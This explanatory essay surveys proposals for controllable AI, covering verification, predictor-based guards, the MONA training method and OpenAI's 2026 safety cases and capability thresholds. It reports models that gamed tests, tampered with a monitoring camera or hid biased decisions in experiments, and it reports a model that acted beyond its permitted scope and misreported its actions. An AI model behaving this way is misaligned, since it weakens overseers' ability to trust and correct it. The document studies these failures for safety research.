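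The proof reduces the problem to one that Alan Turing showed in 1936 to be unsolvable. Suppose we had a checker that could determine, for any program, whether running it would ever harm anyone. Take any harmless program $Q$, and write a new program that runs $Q$ and then does something harmful if $Q$ ever finishes. The new program is harmful exactly when $Q$ finishes, so we could use the checker to find out whether $Q$ finishes. Turing proved that no program can determine this correctly for every $Q$, so the checker can't exist.

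This is a valid argument about a checker that has to work for *every* program. A less ambitious checker could approve only programs it can prove safe and reject the rest, including many harmless ones. Makers who run only approved programs don't need to know whether the others are safe. Gabriel Melo, Marcos Máximo and colleagues (2025) made this reply in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They accept that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, meaning that it behaves as its makers intend. But they point out that people could build endlessly many models from components with proven properties, and they propose building AI systems that way.

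Programmers have already proved that some demanding software meets its specification. Gerwin Klein and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, did this for the core of an operating system, which had about 8,700 lines of C. The proof took about 20 person-years. The programmers wrote the code with the proof in mind, so they didn't have to solve Turing's halting problem.

A trained network does a fixed amount of calculation per output, so Turing's halting problem doesn't arise for a single output. But a network with only 300 yes-or-no inputs has about $2 \times 10^{90}$ possible input combinations. That is too many to test one by one, so checking them all requires an argument that covers many at once.

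The undecidability argument is therefore a poor reason to think that nobody can build a controllable system. It does count against finding a program by unrestricted search and then using a general test to check whether it is safe. But one could still search for a program together with a proof that it is safe. The proof's correctness doesn't depend on how it was found, and a small program that people fully understand can check it.

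### Verification against a world model

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed extending this approach from software to what AI systems do in the world. In their framework, a world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines the acceptable effects, and a verifier must prove that the system meets the specification in the world that the model describes.

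The thermostat is simple enough to verify by hand. Suppose it checks the room temperature once a minute, turning the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise. In the world model, the temperature rises by 0 to 0.3°F each minute with the heater on and falls by 0 to 0.2°F with it off. The specification requires the room to stay between 69°F and 71°F.

If the temperature is now between 69.8°F and 70.3°F, it will still be in that range a minute later. Below 70°F, the heater is on, and the temperature can't pass 70.3°F. At 70°F or above, the heater is off, and the temperature can't fall below 69.8°F. By repeating the argument, we can prove that the room meets the specification forever. The proof doesn't predict any specific temperature, and it covers all the weather that the model allows.

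But if somebody opens a window on a very cold night, the room may cool even with the heater on. The proof is still correct, but it no longer describes this room. Andrew Dickson (2024) made this objection more generally in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argued that proofs apply to symbols, and that nobody has models or measurements of the physical world good enough to give strong guarantees about, for example, what a new virus would do to the human body.

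Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate part of this. They want world models that include their own uncertainty, and guarantees that may be limits on the probability of harm. Engineers can also watch for observations that the model rules out, such as the temperature falling while the thermostat's heater is on, and hand control to a simple backup system when one occurs. This works if the backup system can still prevent the harm at that point. It would have plenty of time to stop a room from freezing, but may not have enough to contain a released virus.

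There is good evidence that verification works on small problems. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues tested networks, each with 300 hidden units, that advise unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. They proved that the networks had some of the desired properties and found inputs that violated others. Later tools can handle larger networks, but nothing close to the size of the most capable language models. Specifying the desired behaviour may be a bigger obstacle than size. Aircraft designers could say precisely which advice was wrong in which situation, but nobody has written a complete specification of harmless behaviour for a general assistant.

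The proposal is therefore most convincing for systems with a narrow task in an environment that engineers already model well, such as a power grid. It requires more foresight than testing does, because the makers have to model in advance what could happen, although they don't need to know what the system will choose.

### A predictor that does not act

Yoshua Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposed separating prediction from action. Their "Scientist AI" would develop theories that explain its data and use them to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. It would not have goals in the world or act to achieve them. People could use it for research, or as a guard that estimates whether an action proposed by another AI system would cause harm.

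The guard would have to consider several theories, because the most likely one may overlook a danger. If $D$ is the data and $T$ ranges over the theories, the probability that action $a$ causes harm is

$$P(\text{harm} \mid a, D) = \sum_T P(\text{harm} \mid a, T)\,P(T \mid D).$$

Suppose an agent wants to save fuel by sealing the vents in a room with a gas heater. According to one theory, which has a probability of 95%, the room gets enough fresh air from elsewhere and the chance of carbon monoxide poisoning is 0.1%. According to the other, it doesn't, and the chance is 40%. The overall probability is

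$$0.95 \times 0.001 + 0.05 \times 0.4 \approx 0.021.$$

A guard that blocks any action with more than a 1% chance of harm would stop the agent, unless the guard used only the more likely theory.

Yudkowsky's objection to Ngo's planner applies here too. Anyone can turn a good predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking which action is most likely to achieve a goal and then taking it. Bengio and colleagues recognise this danger. No property of the predictor can remove it, so the people who run the predictor have to refuse to use it that way.

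Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems which only make predictions will lose out commercially to agents. An agent carries out each step for its owner, and it can also learn better by choosing which data to collect and which calculations to run. Using a predictive system to guard an agent partly avoids this problem, since the agent still does the work, but the guard has to judge the agent's actions quickly enough to be useful and well enough to catch subtle harm.

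A prediction can also change what it predicts. If people trust a predictor that gives a bank a 90% chance of failing, they may withdraw their money and make it fail. One remedy is to ask the predictor what would happen if nobody saw its answer, though that isn't always what the person asking needs to know.

Most of the support for the proposal comes from theory. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) derives limits on the probability of harm and tests guards of this kind in a small simulated gambling problem. This is a reasonable first step, but it doesn't show that training can produce a predictor with well-calibrated estimates about the real world, or one without goals. The chess experiments give some reason for caution, because a network that only had to output good moves learned to look several moves ahead. This shows that a network may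 acquire abilities its makers never specified, although looking ahead isn't the same as having goals of its own.

### Foresight supplied by the overseer

Sebastian Farquhar, Vikrant Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) took almost the opposite approach in *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"). Their system acts, but its training gives it no incentive to set up later rewards.

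In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for the rewards that come after it. With MONA, it gets credit only for its immediate reward $r_t$ and for an overseer's approval $A$, which the overseer gives without seeing how things turn out:

$$\text{ordinary: } r_t + r_{t+1} + r_{t+2} + \dots \qquad\quad \text{MONA: } r_t + A(s_t, a_t).$$

Suppose a program first decides where to mount a thermometer and then runs the heater. Its reward depends on whether the thermometer reads 70°F and how little fuel the heater burned. If the thermometer is right above the heater, a little heat is enough and the program scores 9, though the room stays cold. If the thermometer is in the middle of the room, the program scores 6. Ordinary training therefore teaches the program to mount the thermometer above the heater. Under MONA, the later score has no effect on that decision. An overseer who realises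 the room would stay cold might instead give the position above the heater 2 points and the middle of the room 8, so the program learns to choose the middle.

The overseer doesn't have to notice every trick. If she sees nothing wrong with either position and gives both 5 points, her scores don't favor the bad one. Under ordinary training, the program would have found the bad one by trial and kept it.

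Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings:

- A language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were too easy, so its measured reward rose while its programs got worse. With an overseer judging the tests themselves, the model didn't learn to do this.
- A model prepared information from loan applications and then used it to decide on the loans. With ordinary training, it learned to let an applicant's nationality influence the decision in a way that was hard to notice. With MONA, it didn't.
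- In a small grid world, an agent was supposed to deliver one box while a camera watched. Ordinary training taught it to interfere with the camera and deliver more boxes for extra reward. An agent trained with MONA delivered one.

These experiments compare MONA directly with the usual method, so it has better evidence than the other two proposals have for general agents. But the settings were designed so that cheating took more than one step and an overseer could recognise good first steps. The language tasks were only two steps long, whereas in a long project an overseer may have to judge thousands of steps, many useful only in combination.

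MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, so it offers less protection when a system can do more in one step. It also can't teach a strategy whose value the overseer doesn't recognise. If mounting the thermometer in an odd corner works best for reasons she doesn't understand, ordinary training may find that placement, but MONA won't. This could make MONA unattractive to companies in fields where AI systems already have better judgement than their overseers.

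The approach relies on an agent being able to pursue immediate results optimally without knowing what follows later, as the theorem about myopic agents implies. It doesn't guarantee that the agent lacks such knowledge. A language model may have learned to plan before this training begins, as the rhyming experiments suggest, and MONA only avoids rewarding it for plans that the overseer didn't approve. The overseer, rather than the agent, has to predict the consequences, much as the clerk at the lock factory worked out each combination for the customer.

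### What developers did in 2026

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to document their safety arguments before continuing to train their most advanced models by reinforcement learning. The proposal followed several incidents in which OpenAI's AI agents had acted on outside systems without authorisation. Ideally, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the documentation would amount to a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases.

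The proposed rules combine prediction with feedback. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, says that someone who didn't write the safety case must write a dissent that looks for flaws in it. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the training run. Once the run starts, it pauses automatically if nobody responds in time to a high-priority alert. A company needs both the advance review and the alerts because it can't fully trust its predictions or safely learn from every mistake.

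OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and admits that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each level of capability brings new complexity. This is much the same difficulty as the missing error bound. An engineer who strengthens a controller can calculate how good her model of the system must now be, but AI developers have no such calculation for the next, more capable AI model. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* also notes that the guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the use of finished models.

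On the same day, OpenAI said it had shelved the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, planned for October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking back. In some tests it also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

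In this case, OpenAI controlled an outcome without having predicted its system's behaviour. It trained the model, observed what the model did and withheld it from the public. The decision is evidence that such testing can find a serious fault, and that a company will sometimes accept the commercial cost of acting on it. It is weaker evidence about safety overall, because outsiders have mostly OpenAI's own account of the tests, and test results can't show how many faults were missed. Inaccurate reports are also a particular problem for this method because it depends on finding out what the system has done.

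By November, OpenAI was relying heavily on restricting what its models could do. It said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that it couldn't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research. The company therefore considered it responsible to train its most advanced models without live internet access, and it used monitoring and several other layers of protection in case one failed. The chess program is safe for a similar reason, since it can only choose among legal moves. But as a model approaches release, OpenAI has to give it more access and depend more on how it behaves.

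OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, called for limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. It argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. Control doesn't always seem to require understanding, since a novice can safely run a chess program whose moves she doesn't understand. But she can do so because the program has few options and a known goal, and neither may be true of the systems OpenAI has in mind.

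OpenAI proposed a series of capability thresholds that developers could cross only after showing they have adequate safeguards. The first would focus on whether people can monitor what a model is doing, which OpenAI says has become harder as models have become more capable. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the idea to an essay that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published eight days earlier.

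OpenAI would measure capability using perplexity and other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations, so a lower number is better.

A threshold based mainly on perplexity would treat a model's ability to predict as a measure of its ability to bring things about. One can improve without the other, as when a chess network got better at solving puzzles and then lost most of its games against its earlier version. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity doesn't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report. A model could therefore become much better at reaching goals without crossing the threshold.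 InfoCom adds that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories, and that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published scores because they come from the company's internal code.
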